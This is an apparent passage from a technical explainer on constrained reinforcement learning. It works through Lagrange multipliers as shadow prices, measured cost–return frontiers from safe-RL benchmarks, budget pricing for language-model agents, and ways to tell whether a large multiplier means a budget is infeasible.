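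This allows a bisection search, which tries the midpoint of an interval of multipliers and keeps the half that contains the solution. For the robot with a budget of 3 and a starting interval of 0 to 10, the first midpoint is 5. The robot chooses B, which is under budget, so λ must be lower. The next midpoints are 2.5, which is again too high, and 1.25, which is too low. Ten steps shrink the interval about a thousandfold. (The published pseudocode raises λ when spending is under budget, which contradicts the theorem.)

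Customers with equal prices can still be treated differently. In one simulated run by Boutilier and Lu, each customer had an expected budget of 10 and average spending was 10.01, but about a third of customers cost more than 10. Requiring every customer to stay within 10 reduced the total value from 18,110 to 6,329. The company's total spending also varied, and it exceeded the global budget in 13 of 30 trials, by up to 11.7%, until the algorithm began to redistribute the remaining money at every step.

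The equal-price rule also assumes that a unit of cost does the same harm wherever it occurs. Bumps in a hospital ward and in a warehouse are not interchangeable, and weighting them by average harm may not be enough. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that when regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones, even if the trading ratios reflect expected marginal benefits. When the benefits are independent across goods, tradable limits are never the best instrument. The manager may therefore do better with two separate budgets if harm rises steeply at each site and doesn't depend on what happens at the other.

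### Frontiers measured from trained agents

A designer who can't calculate the frontier can estimate it by training agents with different weights on cost. The largest such study, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026), used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In four, a simple robot navigates among hazards. In the other four, a legged robot must run as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit.

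For each of the eight tasks, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They also trained agents at each of two cost limits with three methods: a fixed multiplier chosen for that limit, dual ascent, and PID control without its derivative term. With ten random seeds for each setting, this came to 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training.

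The measured frontiers had three kinds of shape. On PointCircle, return rose steeply until cost reached about 20, then slowly. On PointButton, the slope was nearly constant. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter until about 300 and then steep again. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing algorithms at cost limits from both steep and flat parts of each curve, because an algorithm that does well on one part may do badly on another.

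The study's own comparison supports this advice. Among methods whose average cost was within the limit, dual ascent had the highest return in 7 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, PID control in 6 and the fixed multiplier in 2. No method met the limit in the remaining combination. On PointPush, dual ascent was best at a limit of 10 and PID control at 25. Some of these results depend on tiny overruns, such as an average cost of 25.35 against a limit of 25, and the comparison included only one setting of the PID constants.

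Spoor and colleagues don't publish numerical slopes. The last column below gives estimates from the dual ascent results, calculated by dividing the difference in average return between the two limits by the difference in average cost. The multipliers are not prices in the original units because the code rescales gradients. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals based on the variation in return between seeds, and would be wider if they included the variation in cost.

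| Task | Recommended limits | Costs reached | Returns | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 20, 150 | 9.6 and 19.9 | 42.4 and 41.8 | −0.06 ± 0.69 |
| PointGoal | 15, 40 | 9.1 and 25.5 | 6.6 and 22.8 | 0.98 ± 0.14 |
| PointButton | 50, 150 | 7.8 and 26.7 | 0.5 and 5.6 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |
| PointPush | 10, 50 | 8.9 and 25.4 | 0.6 and 4.4 | 0.23 ± 0.08 |
| Hopper | 5, 200, 400 | 24.5 and 357.8 | 1,683 and 1,683 | 0.00 ± 0.27 |
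| Walker2d | 5, 400 | 22.6 and 381.7 | 3,128 and 3,400 | 0.76 ± 0.73 |
| HalfCheetah | 5, 400 | 22.3 and 315.4 | 2,746 and 2,940 | 0.66 ± 1.61 |
| Ant | 5, 400 | 27.8 and 323.5 | 3,387 and 2,727 | −2.23 ± 2.21 |

Only the slopes for PointGoal, PointButton and PointPush are precise enough to guide a choice. On PointGoal, a designer with w = 0.5 should prefer the limit of 25 to the limit of 10, and one with w = 2 should prefer 10. The designer can also use the slope to estimate how much return a safety margin would sacrifice. At the limit of 25, dual ascent's average cost on PointGoal had a standard deviation of 0.56 across seeds, so a margin of two standard deviations would reduce return by about 1.1 units, or 5%.

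The negative slope for Ant can't belong to the true frontier, because a larger budget never lowers the best return. The agents trained with the larger budget could have used the same policies as those trained with the smaller one and got higher returns. On PointCircle, agents with fixed multipliers returned 43 and 45 at costs of 4 and 5, so most of the steep part of the frontier probably lies well below the recommended limit of 20.

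Slopes also can't be compared directly between tasks, because they depend on the units of return and cost. Spoor and colleagues describe the running tasks as generally more restrictive because their curves are steeper, although they note that the steepness reflects the scales of return and cost. PointGoal and Walker2d have similar slopes in the table, but at the midpoints a 1% larger budget raises the return by about 1.2% on PointGoal and only about 0.05% on Walker2d.

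### Why a measured frontier can bend upwards

The theorem that V*(d) is concave applies to the best policy at each budget. Trained agents are often not the best, so Hopper's curve can have a flat stretch between two steep ones without contradicting the theorem. Perfect training with a fixed weight on cost could never produce such a dent. A point in the dent lies below the straight line between two other points on the curve. The penalised return, J_R − λJ_C, changes linearly along that line, so the policy at at least one end has a higher penalised return than the policy in the dent, whatever the weight.

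Randomising between agents removes the dent. One group of Hopper agents reached a return of 1,683 at a cost of 24.5, and another reached 1,980 at a cost of 429. Using the second group for a random 82% of episodes and the first for the rest would give an average return of about 1,927 at a cost of 358. Dual ascent reached only 1,683 at that cost. The size of the gain is uncertain, because results varied so much between seeds that the difference of 245 is only about 1.5 standard errors, but the method works for any set of trained agents. A designer should therefore draw the lowest concave curve that has no measured point above it, and read the slopes from it.

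The curve still describes only one training method. In a preliminary test on PointCircle with five seeds, Spoor and colleagues replaced the learning algorithm PPO with SAC and got a different frontier with a worse trade-off. A better algorithm could change both the price and the best budget.

### Prices for language-model agents

Language-model agents also use resources that designers want to limit, such as tokens, tool calls and time. In CLAUSE, the question-answering system of Zhao and colleagues, the part that edits the evidence graph scores each possible edit and makes it only if the score exceeds the price of an edit. Other parts learn to stop searching, or to stop adding text, when the expected benefit falls below the price of a step or a token. An operator can set either hard caps on edits, steps and tokens or fixed prices for them, without retraining the system.

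In tests on MetaQA, a set of questions about films, the full system answered 87.3% of two-step questions correctly. With prices fixed during training, it answered 84.6% correctly, took 6% longer and explored 15% more of the graph. Because edits, steps and tokens have separate prices, each price can be adjusted on its own, whereas a single multiplier would raise or lower all three together.

The learned multipliers in CLAUSE are harder to interpret. At a latency budget of 0.7, Zhao and colleagues' training method met the constraints in 34% of cases, against 12% for a method without multipliers, but averaged a latency cost of 0.738. They report a multiplier of 0.004 as a sign of strong constraint learning. If the cost and the budget are on the same scale, dual ascent would still have been raising the latency multiplier, so its value wouldn't yet measure what extra latency is worth.

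*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to work within whatever budget the user states. It uses two sizes of the language model Qwen3.5 on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday requests by writing code, and on BabyAI, a simple grid world. At every turn, the agent sees its total and remaining budget. Without this training, the larger model solved only 37% of AppWorld tasks within 36 steps, although it saw the same budget information.

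Two of the eleven training objectives they compared use learned prices. For each training budget b, the designer sets the largest acceptable probability of overspending, δ, and the algorithm learns a multiplier λ_b. The simpler version, called Rate, gives the agent

R − Λ_b × (1 if it overspent, otherwise 0), where Λ_b = λ_b / p(b)

Here R is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failure, and p(b) is the probability of drawing budget b during training. Dividing by p(b) corrects for how often each budget is drawn.

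The choice to use separate multipliers deliberately gives up the gains from equal prices. With one pooled constraint, an agent could often overspend on tight budgets and compensate by underspending on generous ones. The agent might solve more tasks overall, but a user who stated a tight budget would not get what they asked for.

Unlike CLAUSE's prices, λ_b would also, if training had converged, measure the extra success from letting the agent overspend more often, not from allowing it more tokens or steps. To value a larger budget, a designer can give a trained agent different budgets and measure how often it succeeds within each. Because one policy covers the whole range, this takes much less compute than training a new agent for every point on the frontier.

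Learned prices alone were not enough. The second version, Dual, adds a penalty that grows with the amount of overspending. Its success rate averaged 2.9 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, the smallest gap in the comparison. The gap was 7.5 points for Rate and 3.3 points for Gate, a simple rule that gives no reward for any task that exceeds its budget and needs no multiplier. Most comparisons used one seed, so small differences between methods may not replicate. Lamb and colleagues also cap the prices, at 1 for Rate and 0.5 for Dual's learned part. A capped price can stop rising while the agent still overspends too often, so a strict budget needs an external cutoff.

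### Why not put the price in the reward?

A designer who knows w could have the agent maximise r − wc instead of setting a budget. Economists have long debated the same choice for pollution, which a government can tax or limit directly. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) shows that the two methods give the same result when the problem is convex and the planner knows all costs and benefits exactly, but different results when the planner has to set the price or limit before knowing the true costs.

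In a CMDP, the uncertain quantity is the frontier. Suppose that the shadow price falls by k for each extra unit of budget, and that the harm of one more unit of cost rises by m. The designer sets either a budget or a fixed price that would be best on average. If the true shadow price turns out to be higher than expected by e, an agent with a fixed price will use e/k more cost than planned. This adds e²/(2k) to the return after subtracting harm at the expected rate, but the rising harm takes away me²/(2k²). Averaging over errors with variance σ² gives Weitzman's central formula in these terms:

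expected advantage of a fixed price over a fixed budget = σ²(k − m) / (2k²)

A fixed price is better than a budget if k is larger than m, and worse if k is smaller. When every bump costs the same to repair, m is zero and the objection is right. Suppose w = 1 and the designer has set a budget of 4, but route C really costs 5. An agent with a fixed price of 1 still takes C, and its return minus the harm is 12 − 5 = 7. An agent with a budget of 4 has to mix B and C, and gets about 10.67 − 4 = 6.67.

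Now suppose that each bump beyond an average of 4 per trip does three times as much harm. The agent with the fixed price still takes C, because its reward doesn't include this extra harm, and its net result falls to 12 − 4 − 3 = 5. The budgeted agent still gets 6.67. A limit is therefore more useful than a fixed price when harm rises sharply at some level, as it does when a machine breaks or, in Weitzman's example, when a river becomes unfit for swimming.

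Limits also work better than fixed prices when the frontier is made of straight pieces. Between corners, k is zero, so a tiny error in the price can move the agent from one corner to the next, as it does when the robot's fixed price is close to 2. At a corner, small errors have no effect with either method.

Weitzman finds that prices become more attractive when there are many users whose costs vary independently, because each user responds to its own costs and the errors in the total partly cancel out. A shared budget with one multiplier has some of the advantages of both prices and fixed limits, since the designer fixes the total and the common price divides it among users according to what each can gain.

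### When the reward is wrong

Weitzman's planner is uncertain about costs but still measures them correctly. In reinforcement learning, the reward may be wrong, and the agent will optimise it anyway. For example, a bug might give route D a score of 25 instead of 13.

With a fixed price of 2, the penalised scores of A, B, C and D are 0, 4, 4 and 9. The robot takes D on every trip, at a cost of 8. With a budget of 3, it mixes five trips on B with one on D, and its cost stays at 3. Route C disappears from the mix because B and D together now appear to earn more at the same cost. The shadow price rises from 2 to

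(25 − 8) / (8 − 2) ≈ 2.83

The budget limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. The robot's true return falls from 10 to about 8.83. If a bump is really worth 2 units of reward, the budgeted robot loses about 1.17 per trip because of the error, whereas the robot with the fixed price loses 7. Under the budget, a larger error can do only limited further damage. Even if the bug gave D a score of 100, the robot could take D on at most two trips in seven, with A on the others, and would still average three bumps.

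This protection disappears if the designer uses the faulty price to choose the budget. A manager with w = 2.5 should tighten the budget from 3 to 2, because the true price is 2. But the faulty price is 2.83, so the manager would relax the budget instead, and would keep relaxing it up to 8 because the faulty price stays the same. The robot would then take D on every trip, just as it did with the fixed price.

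In a shared budget, the error also affects users whose rewards are correct. Suppose the bug affects only the second of the two robots that share 6 units, and gives its route D a score of 25 instead of 6.5. The greedy split then moves two units of budget from the first robot to the second. The first robot's return falls from 12 to 8, and the true total falls from 16 to about 11.4.

A sudden rise in the shadow price without a change in the task suggests that something is wrong with the scores. Before relaxing a budget because its price is high, the designer should look at what the agent would do with the extra budget and check that the gain is real.

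A budget does not protect against errors in the recorded cost. If the bug recorded D's cost as 1 instead of 8, the robot would take D on every trip under any budget of at least 1. At a budget of 3, the recorded cost would be two units under budget and the shadow price would be zero, but the robot would average eight bumps per trip.

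## Does a large multiplier mean that the budget is almost impossible to meet?

A multiplier that climbs to 50 during training means that the budget is almost impossible to meet if 50 is the optimal multiplier, λ*, and is large compared with the range of possible returns. But a budget can be almost impossible to meet and still have a low shadow price. If no policy can meet the budget, λ* doesn't exist, and dual ascent raises the training multiplier indefinitely.

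### What a high price implies about slack

At λ*, no policy's Lagrangian exceeds V*(d). For any policy π̄ whose cost is below the budget by some positive amount c, this means that

J_R(π̄) + λ*c ≤ V*(d)

Rearranging gives an upper bound on the price:

λ* ≤ (V*(d) − J_R(π̄)) / c

At a budget of 3, route A has a slack of 2 and returns 2, so the robot's multiplier can be at most (10 − 2)/2 = 4. Route B has a slack of 1 and returns 8, which gives a bound of 2, the multiplier's exact value. Any policy with some slack gives a bound, and the designer can use the lowest.

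The same inequality limits the slack. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, then every policy satisfies

c ≤ R / λ*

The robot's returns range from 2 to 13, so R = 11. In a task with this range and a multiplier of 1,100, no policy's cost could be more than 0.01 below the budget. The robot's multiplier of 2 only shows that the slack is at most 5.5, which adds no information when the budget is 3. A multiplier is therefore large enough to imply that the budget is almost impossible to meet when R/λ* is small compared with the budget. Rescaling the rewards changes R and λ* by the same factor, so this comparison, unlike the multiplier alone, does not depend on the units of reward.

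A policy with slack also limits how much reward a tighter budget can take away. To tighten the budget by κ, the agent can blend its best policy with π̄, giving π̄ a weight of κ/c. The blend saves at least κ in cost, so

V*(d) − V*(d − κ) ≤ (κ/c) × (V*(d) − J_R(π̄))

Cutting the robot's budget from 3 to 2.5 can therefore reduce its reward by at most a quarter of the difference between 10 and 2, which is 2 units. The actual reduction is 1. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* proves a version of this bound for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its algorithm trains on a slightly tighter budget so that estimation errors don't cause violations. By the bound, tightening the budget by κ lowers the return by at most κ/φ, where φ is the slack of some known policy.

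The paper also proves that the optimal multipliers of the tightened problem add up to at most 2/φ. If the margin uses at most half of the slack φ, at least φ/2 remains, and dividing a return range of 1 by φ/2 gives 2/φ. The algorithm keeps its multipliers within twice this limit. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) similarly caps each multiplier at 4H/Ξ, where H is the number of steps in an episode and Ξ is the slack. With 1,000 steps and a slack of 10, the cap is 400.

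Such a cap can be too low if the designer overestimates the slack. Suppose the robot's budget is 1.1 and the designer wrongly believes that some route has a slack of 2. The cap would then be 11/2 = 5.5, but the robot doesn't switch from B to A until the multiplier reaches 6. It would keep taking route B, at a cost of 2, however long it trained. A multiplier that stays at its cap is therefore a reason to check the assumed slack.

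### Nearly impossible budgets with low prices

A budget of 1.1 is only 0.1 above the lowest budget that any policy can meet, yet the shadow price there is 6, and it is still 6 at a budget of 1.0001. Near the limit, the shadow price depends on how much reward the robot gains by moving from its safest route to the next one on the frontier, and this gain can be small. If route A had a reward of 12 instead of 2, the frontier would run straight from A to D, and the shadow price would be (13 − 12)/(8 − 1), or about 0.14. If A had a reward of 13, the shadow price would be zero at every budget above 1, because the safest route would also have the highest reward.

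In a finite CMDP, the frontier has finitely many straight pieces, so the price just above the limit can't exceed the slope of the steepest piece. The price can grow without bound only if the frontier becomes vertical, which can happen when the agent chooses from a continuous range of actions. Suppose a robot can travel at any speed s between 0 and 1, earning a reward of s and incurring a cost of 1 + s². Its best speed at a budget d is √(d − 1), so V*(d) = √(d − 1), and the price is 1/(2√(d − 1)).

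| Budget | Four-route robot | Four-route robot if A paid 12 | Robot with variable speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 1.1 | 6 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 1.01 | 6 | 0.14 | 5 |
| 1.0001 | 6 | 0.14 | 50 |

The variable-speed robot's multiplier diverges because the first small increase in speed adds reward but almost no cost. At a budget of 1.01, however, it is still smaller than the four-route robot's multiplier.

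In *Resilient Constrained Learning*, Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) study how to relax limits in machine learning, and call a limit difficult if the best achievable loss is sensitive to it. In an illustration with a single limit and a differentiable optimal value, they write that this sensitivity "diverges" as the limit approaches the point of infeasibility. This is true of curves like the square root but not of all differentiable frontiers. For example, if the smallest feasible budget is 1, the frontier V*(d) = (d − 1) − (d − 1)²/4 is smooth and concave for budgets between 1 and 3, and its slope never exceeds 1.

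Hounie and colleagues assume that every loss lies between −B and B, so if some model meets the limit with slack c, the sensitivity can be at most 2B/c. This upper bound goes to infinity as the largest possible slack shrinks to zero, but the sensitivity itself may stay far below it, as it does for the four-route robot. A designer who looks for nearly impossible limits by picking out the highest multipliers can therefore miss some of them.

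### A budget with no slack at all

At a budget of 1, the robot can only take route A. For any λ of at least 6, A is the best penalised route and its Lagrangian is 2 − λ(1 − 1) = 2, so every such λ is optimal. The shadow price is 6 for relaxing the budget and infinite for tightening it, because no policy could meet a tighter budget.

Dual ascent does not necessarily find the lowest of these multipliers, because it stops as soon as the robot takes route A and the cost equals the budget. If λ starts at 0 and the step size is 1, the first trip on route D raises λ to 7, where it stays. If λ starts at 50, it stays at 50. Random errors in the measured cost would make λ wander, since nothing systematically lowers it while it is above 6. A very large multiplier here could solve the dual problem and still greatly overstate the value of a larger budget.

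### Budgets that no policy can meet

Every route exceeds a budget of 0.5. Dual ascent, starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, goes through four stages.

| Updates | Route | Rise in λ per update | λ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 to 5 | C | 0.35 | 2.15 |
| 6 to 31 | B | 0.15 | 6.05 |
| 32 onwards | A | 0.05 | no limit |

The last rate shows how far the budget is from being feasible. Dividing 0.05 by the step size gives 0.5, the smallest possible violation, so the lowest feasible budget is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The size of λ doesn't show this, because it depends on how long training has run. λ is 54.5 after 1,000 updates and 104.5 after 2,000.

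The calculation works because a large enough multiplier makes the agent minimise cost and ignore differences in reward. For the four routes, this happens once λ passes 6. With variable speed, the best penalised speed is 1/(2λ), so the cost approaches 1 and the rise in λ per update approaches 0.05 without reaching it. If the budget is instead a feasible 1.1, route A leaves a slack of 0.1, so λ falls by 0.01 per update whenever it is above 6, and settles at 6.

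As the multiplier grows, weak duality can prove that a budget is infeasible. At a budget of 0.5 and λ = 5, the best route is B, whose Lagrangian is 8 − 5 × 1.5 = 0.5. Any policy within the budget would therefore return at most 0.5. But every route returns at least 2, so no policy can meet the budget. In general, a budget is infeasible if the dual function falls below the lowest possible return. The proof needs the true maximum of the Lagrangian or an upper bound on it. A trained agent gives only a lower bound, because a better agent might reach a higher value. Using the value from a poorly trained agent could therefore make a feasible budget appear infeasible.

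Solvers for linear programs use the same kind of evidence. In *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming*, Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2021) study a method that, like dual ascent, alternates between improving the solution and adjusting the multipliers. They prove that when a problem is infeasible but its dual isn't, the solution settles while the multipliers grow at a steady rate in a fixed direction. The robot likewise takes route A forever while λ keeps rising, so a stable policy doesn't show that the budget is feasible.

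Applegate and colleagues estimate the direction and rate of the multipliers' growth in three ways: from the latest change in the multipliers, from their current values divided by the number of updates, and from twice their running average divided by the number of updates plus one. For the robot after 1,000 updates, dividing these estimates by the step size gives estimated violations of 0.5, 0.545 and about 0.59. The latest change is exact once the robot settles on route A, while the other two still include the larger violations from the start of the run. But the latest change can converge more slowly in general, and they recommend checking all three. Their theorems cover linear programs with exact updates, so the theorems support this reading much better for a known finite CMDP than for a neural network.

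When an agent can meet several limits separately but not together, the direction in which the multipliers grow shows which limits conflict. Suppose the four routes take 9, 5, 3 and 2 minutes, and the manager allows an average of 2 bumps and 4 minutes per trip. Route B meets the bump limit and route C meets the time limit. But no mix of routes can meet both, because bumps and minutes add up to at least 7 on every route and the budgets add up to 6. Under dual ascent with a step size of 0.1, the robot ends up taking B on about three quarters of its trips and C on the rest. It then exceeds each limit by 0.5 on average, so both multipliers rise by about 0.05 per update. This equal growth corresponds to the equal weights on bumps and minutes in the sum that proves the conflict. If there were a third limit whose multiplier stayed bounded, the proof could leave it out, and relaxing it wouldn't resolve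 the conflict.

### An impossible limit in a trained agent

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) tested an impossible limit by requiring a video game agent to navigate an arena without touching the ground. After 7.5 million steps, a feasible limit replaced this one for the last 2.5 million. With ordinary dual ascent, the multiplier kept growing during the impossible phase. The estimates of future reward and cost that guide the agent's learning then became very inaccurate, and its performance collapsed.

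A very large multiplier makes policy updates very large too, so an agent can lose the ability to meet even feasible limits. Violations that persist after that point are weak evidence of whether the budget can be met. A feasible behaviour that takes a long time to discover can also drive the multiplier up, and Roy and colleagues designed their experiment to imitate this case.

They prevent the collapse by normalising the weights on the reward and the limits so that they always add up to 1:

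λₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here a₀ is a constant and zₖ is the number the algorithm adjusts for limit k. The reward gets the remaining weight, λ₀. In the test with the impossible rule, this normalisation kept both the multiplier and the learning errors bounded. It also hides the signs of infeasibility, because a normalised weight can level off just below 1 while the ratio of the cost weight to the reward weight, λₖ/λ₀, keeps growing. With a single limit, a normalised weight of 0.98 corresponds to an ordinary multiplier of 49, and a weight of 0.99 to a multiplier of 99. Capping an ordinary multiplier also stops its growth, but in effect it relaxes the budget.

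### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier for an average budget can settle at a moderate value even if the limit can't be met in some situations. Suppose half of the robot's trips start in a crowded hall, where every route causes 3 more bumps than usual. With an average budget of 3 bumps, the hall adds 1.5 on average, which leaves 1.5 for the choice of routes and gives a multiplier of 6. But if the manager requires an average of at most 3 bumps from each starting point, no policy can meet the limit in the hall, where even route A causes 4.

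*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) handles such limits by training a neural network that gives a separate multiplier λ(s) for each starting state s. Its motivating example is emergency braking. A car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a collision is inevitable if it starts closer to an obstacle than that. In such a state, the multiplier's gradient is always positive, so dual ascent drives λ(s) to infinity. In the robot example, with a step size of 0.1, the multiplier for the usual starting point would settle at 2, while the multiplier for the hall would keep rising by 0.1 per update forever.

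Ma and colleagues use this to sort states into three groups. The limit doesn't bind where the multiplier is zero, it binds where the multiplier is positive and finite, and no policy can meet it where the multiplier is infinite. Since a network can't output infinity, they chose a threshold of 2 for their navigation tasks, based on the average size of the reward gradient divided by that of the cost gradient.

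This threshold is hard to defend. When the policy has converged and the limit binds, the ratio of the two gradients equals the ordinary finite multiplier, as in the rescaling method of Stooke and colleagues. An average ratio is therefore closer to a typical multiplier than to infinity. A threshold of 2 would classify the robot's budget of 1.1 as infeasible, because its multiplier is 6.

The evidence for the classification is also limited. Ma and colleagues show one episode from each of two tasks. In one, the multiplier exceeded 2 when moving blocks surrounded the agent, then fell quickly after the agent waited for a block to move away. Since the agent escaped, the state may have been difficult rather than infeasible. The evidence for the policies themselves is better, though it doesn't show whether the multipliers identify infeasible states. In 100 test episodes on the same task, their agent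 exceeded a 10% rate of dangerous actions 3 times, whereas three methods with average budgets each exceeded it between 52 and 73 times.

Neural networks also spread errors from one state to others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that raising the multiplier at a dangerous state can raise it at safe states nearby, and that training on other states can lower the multiplier at a state that is still dangerous. In their maps of a navigation task, a network trained by ordinary dual ascent assigned high multipliers almost everywhere at high speeds. A large multiplier at one state could therefore result from updates at neighbouring states.

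Their remedy has two parts. They add a penalty on the square of the violation, which acts at once while the multiplier is still catching up, and they train the network to match a calculated target for each state:

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

F(s) is the expected future violation from s, and ρ is the strength of the penalty. When the limit binds, dividing the rise in the target by ρ gives the violation, just as dividing the robot's rise of 0.05 by the step size does. Across eight simulated tasks with five random seeds each, this method had higher average returns and lower average costs than seven alternatives when results were scaled within each task.

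The improved maps also suggest how to interpret multipliers at infeasible states. A robot that starts inside an obstacle has already violated the limit, so its multiplier should be infinite, but the mapped multipliers inside obstacles were finite and smaller at higher speeds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decrease to faster robots leaving the obstacle sooner. If training stopped while these multipliers were still growing, those for smaller violations would have grown more slowly, so their sizes would rank infeasible states by how much violation is unavoidable. The convergence proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that an optimal multiplier exists.

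Another way to judge feasibility, without using the multiplier, is to estimate for each state the worst violation that the agent will encounter even if it acts as safely as possible. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) survey methods that do this in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*. One of these methods applies the limit and its multiplier only at states where this estimate is zero. Elsewhere, it ignores the reward and minimises the worst violation. Infeasible states then don't push the multiplier up, provided that the agent classifies them correctly. Ganai and colleagues describe finding the full set of feasible states as the main challenge. An advantage of estimating the worst violation is that the calculation doesn't involve the reward, which has no bearing on whether a budget is feasible.

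### Finding out why a multiplier is large

An infeasible budget is only one of several possible causes of a large training multiplier. The table lists the main causes, with a test for each.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No policy meets the budget | Cost levels off above the budget and λ rises steadily | Train on cost alone. The cost stays above the budget. |
| The agent hasn't learned to reduce its cost | Cost is above the budget and λ rises | Train on cost alone. The cost falls below the budget. |
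| Early violations raised λ and it is still falling | Cost is below the budget and λ falls slowly | Restart from a lower λ. It doesn't climb back. |
| The code rescales rewards or costs | Cost is on budget and λ is steady | Convert λ to original units and compare it with R/c. |
| The algorithm increases its own penalty | λ rises faster and faster although the violation doesn't grow | Divide each rise by the penalty used in that update. |
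| New data keep adding difficult states | Violations level off above zero | Stop adding data and continue training. |

Training on cost alone is the most useful of these tests. The designer removes the reward and the multiplier and trains the agent to minimise the expected cost, preferably with several random seeds. Similarly, the classic simplex method for linear programming first solves a "phase-one" problem to find out whether any solution meets the limits. Applegate and colleagues prefer to avoid such extra problems because they roughly double the work, but for a designer who doesn't trust the multiplier, the second run is worth the extra computation.

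The test is conclusive only if the agent's cost is clearly below the budget. The budget is then feasible, and the large multiplier must have another cause. If the cost stays above the budget, either no policy can meet it or the learner failed to find one. Experiments by Roy and colleagues show how easily learners fail. They tried 343 combinations of fixed penalties for three rules about where the agent looks, where it walks and how much energy it keeps. None produced a policy that followed all three rules and did well at the main task. Yet in the same arena, an agent with adaptive multipliers learned to follow five rules and reach its goal, although its runs were more than three times as long.

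In many simulated tasks, an agent can avoid all cost by standing still. The cost-only run will then quickly find a zero-cost policy, which shows that the budget can be met but gives little evidence that the agent can do useful work within it. Roy and colleagues met this problem when they imposed all five rules at once. The agent followed the rules but failed at the task until they also required it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. A designer who needs a minimum level of performance should therefore minimise the cost subject to that minimum. For the robot, requiring a return of at least 8 raises the lowest feasible budget from 1 to 2.

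A multiplier left over from early violations can be especially misleading because it falls most slowly when there is little slack. Suppose λ has risen to 50 by the time a slow learner switches to route A. With a budget of 3 and a step size of 0.1, λ falls by 0.2 per update until it reaches 6, where the robot switches to route B, and then by 0.1 per update. It reaches 2 after a total of 260 updates. With a budget of 1.1, λ falls by only 0.01 per update and needs 4,400 updates to reach 6. Nearly impossible budgets may therefore often come with large training multipliers even when their shadow prices are moderate. To check whether a large multiplier is left over from early violations, the designer can restart from a lower λ with a newly initialised policy, since the old policy may stay cautious after the penalty has fallen.

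When an algorithm adjusts its own penalty, the multiplier can grow faster and faster even if the violation stays the same. Belouadah and colleagues explain that in the standard augmented Lagrangian method, one parameter sets both the penalty on violations and the step size of the multiplier, and the algorithm raises this parameter whenever the violation fails to shrink. If the robot's smallest violation is 0.5 and the parameter doubles at every update from 0.1, λ rises by 0.05, then 0.1, then 0.2. Dividing each rise by the current parameter gives the same violation of 0.5 every time. Zhang and colleagues limit this acceleration by raising the parameter by only 1% at a time and capping it at 5.

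Violations can also persist because the training data keep changing. *BEE* (2026) trains robots on corrections from people who intervene during operation. Its multipliers vary by state, staying near zero where the policy already agrees with the corrections and becoming large where it doesn't. The violation rate levels off well above zero because new corrections keep adding states in which the policy is still wrong. The multipliers are large in those states because the policy is still learning, even if the agent could eventually satisfy the limit in all of them.

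The cost-only run also gives a ceiling for the shadow price. The designer can calculate it by setting c to the slack of the policy that run finds and replacing V*(d) in the upper bound with the return of an agent trained without a cost limit. At a budget of 3, the robot's cost-only run finds route A, with a slack of 2 and a return of 2, and the unconstrained run finds route D, with a return of 13. The shadow price can then be at most (13 − 2)/2 = 5.5, so it can't be 50, the training multiplier in original units. The designer should allow some margin, because the unconstrained agent may not have found the best return. At a budget of 1.1, the shadow price is 6, but the same calculation gives a ceiling of 110, so it can't rule out a multiplier of 50. When the budget is this close to the lowest achievable cost, only a restart or a direct measurement of the slope can show that 50 is too high.

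## How does resilient constrained learning decide which limits to relax?

Resilient constrained learning, which Hounie and colleagues proposed in 2023, determines during training how far to relax a budget that is impossible to meet or that would greatly reduce reward. The designer sets a nominal budget and a penalty for exceeding it, and the algorithm relaxes the budget until relaxing it further would add more to the penalty than to the reward. The name comes from ecology, where a resilient system adapts to disruption by changing how it operates.

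The method was designed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, for instance to recognise objects in pictures. Training minimises an average error, called a loss, while keeping other losses within limits. In CMDP terms, the return corresponds to minus the main loss, and the costs correspond to the limited losses.

### The resilient equilibrium

Let u ≥ 0 be the relaxation, the amount added to the nominal budget d. The relaxation cost h(u) is the designer's charge for it, in units of reward. The charge must start at h(0) = 0, rise with u, and be smooth and convex, so that each further unit costs at least as much as the one before. A resilient equilibrium is a relaxation u* at which the marginal charge equals the shadow price of the relaxed budget:

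h′(u*) = λ*(d + u*)

At a corner of the frontier, h′(u*) only has to lie between the price of relaxing and the price of tightening.

As u grows, the marginal charge never falls, because h is convex, and the shadow price never rises, because the frontier is concave. So if the price starts above the marginal charge, the two must meet, and if it starts below, the best relaxation is zero. Hounie and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists when the losses are bounded and the best loss is a convex function of the relaxation. Beyond some point, relaxing further gains nothing while the charge keeps rising, so the search covers only a bounded range. If h is strictly convex, with no straight pieces, there is only one equilibrium.

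The designer doesn't have to know the frontier to find this point, because the equilibrium also solves a single joint problem:

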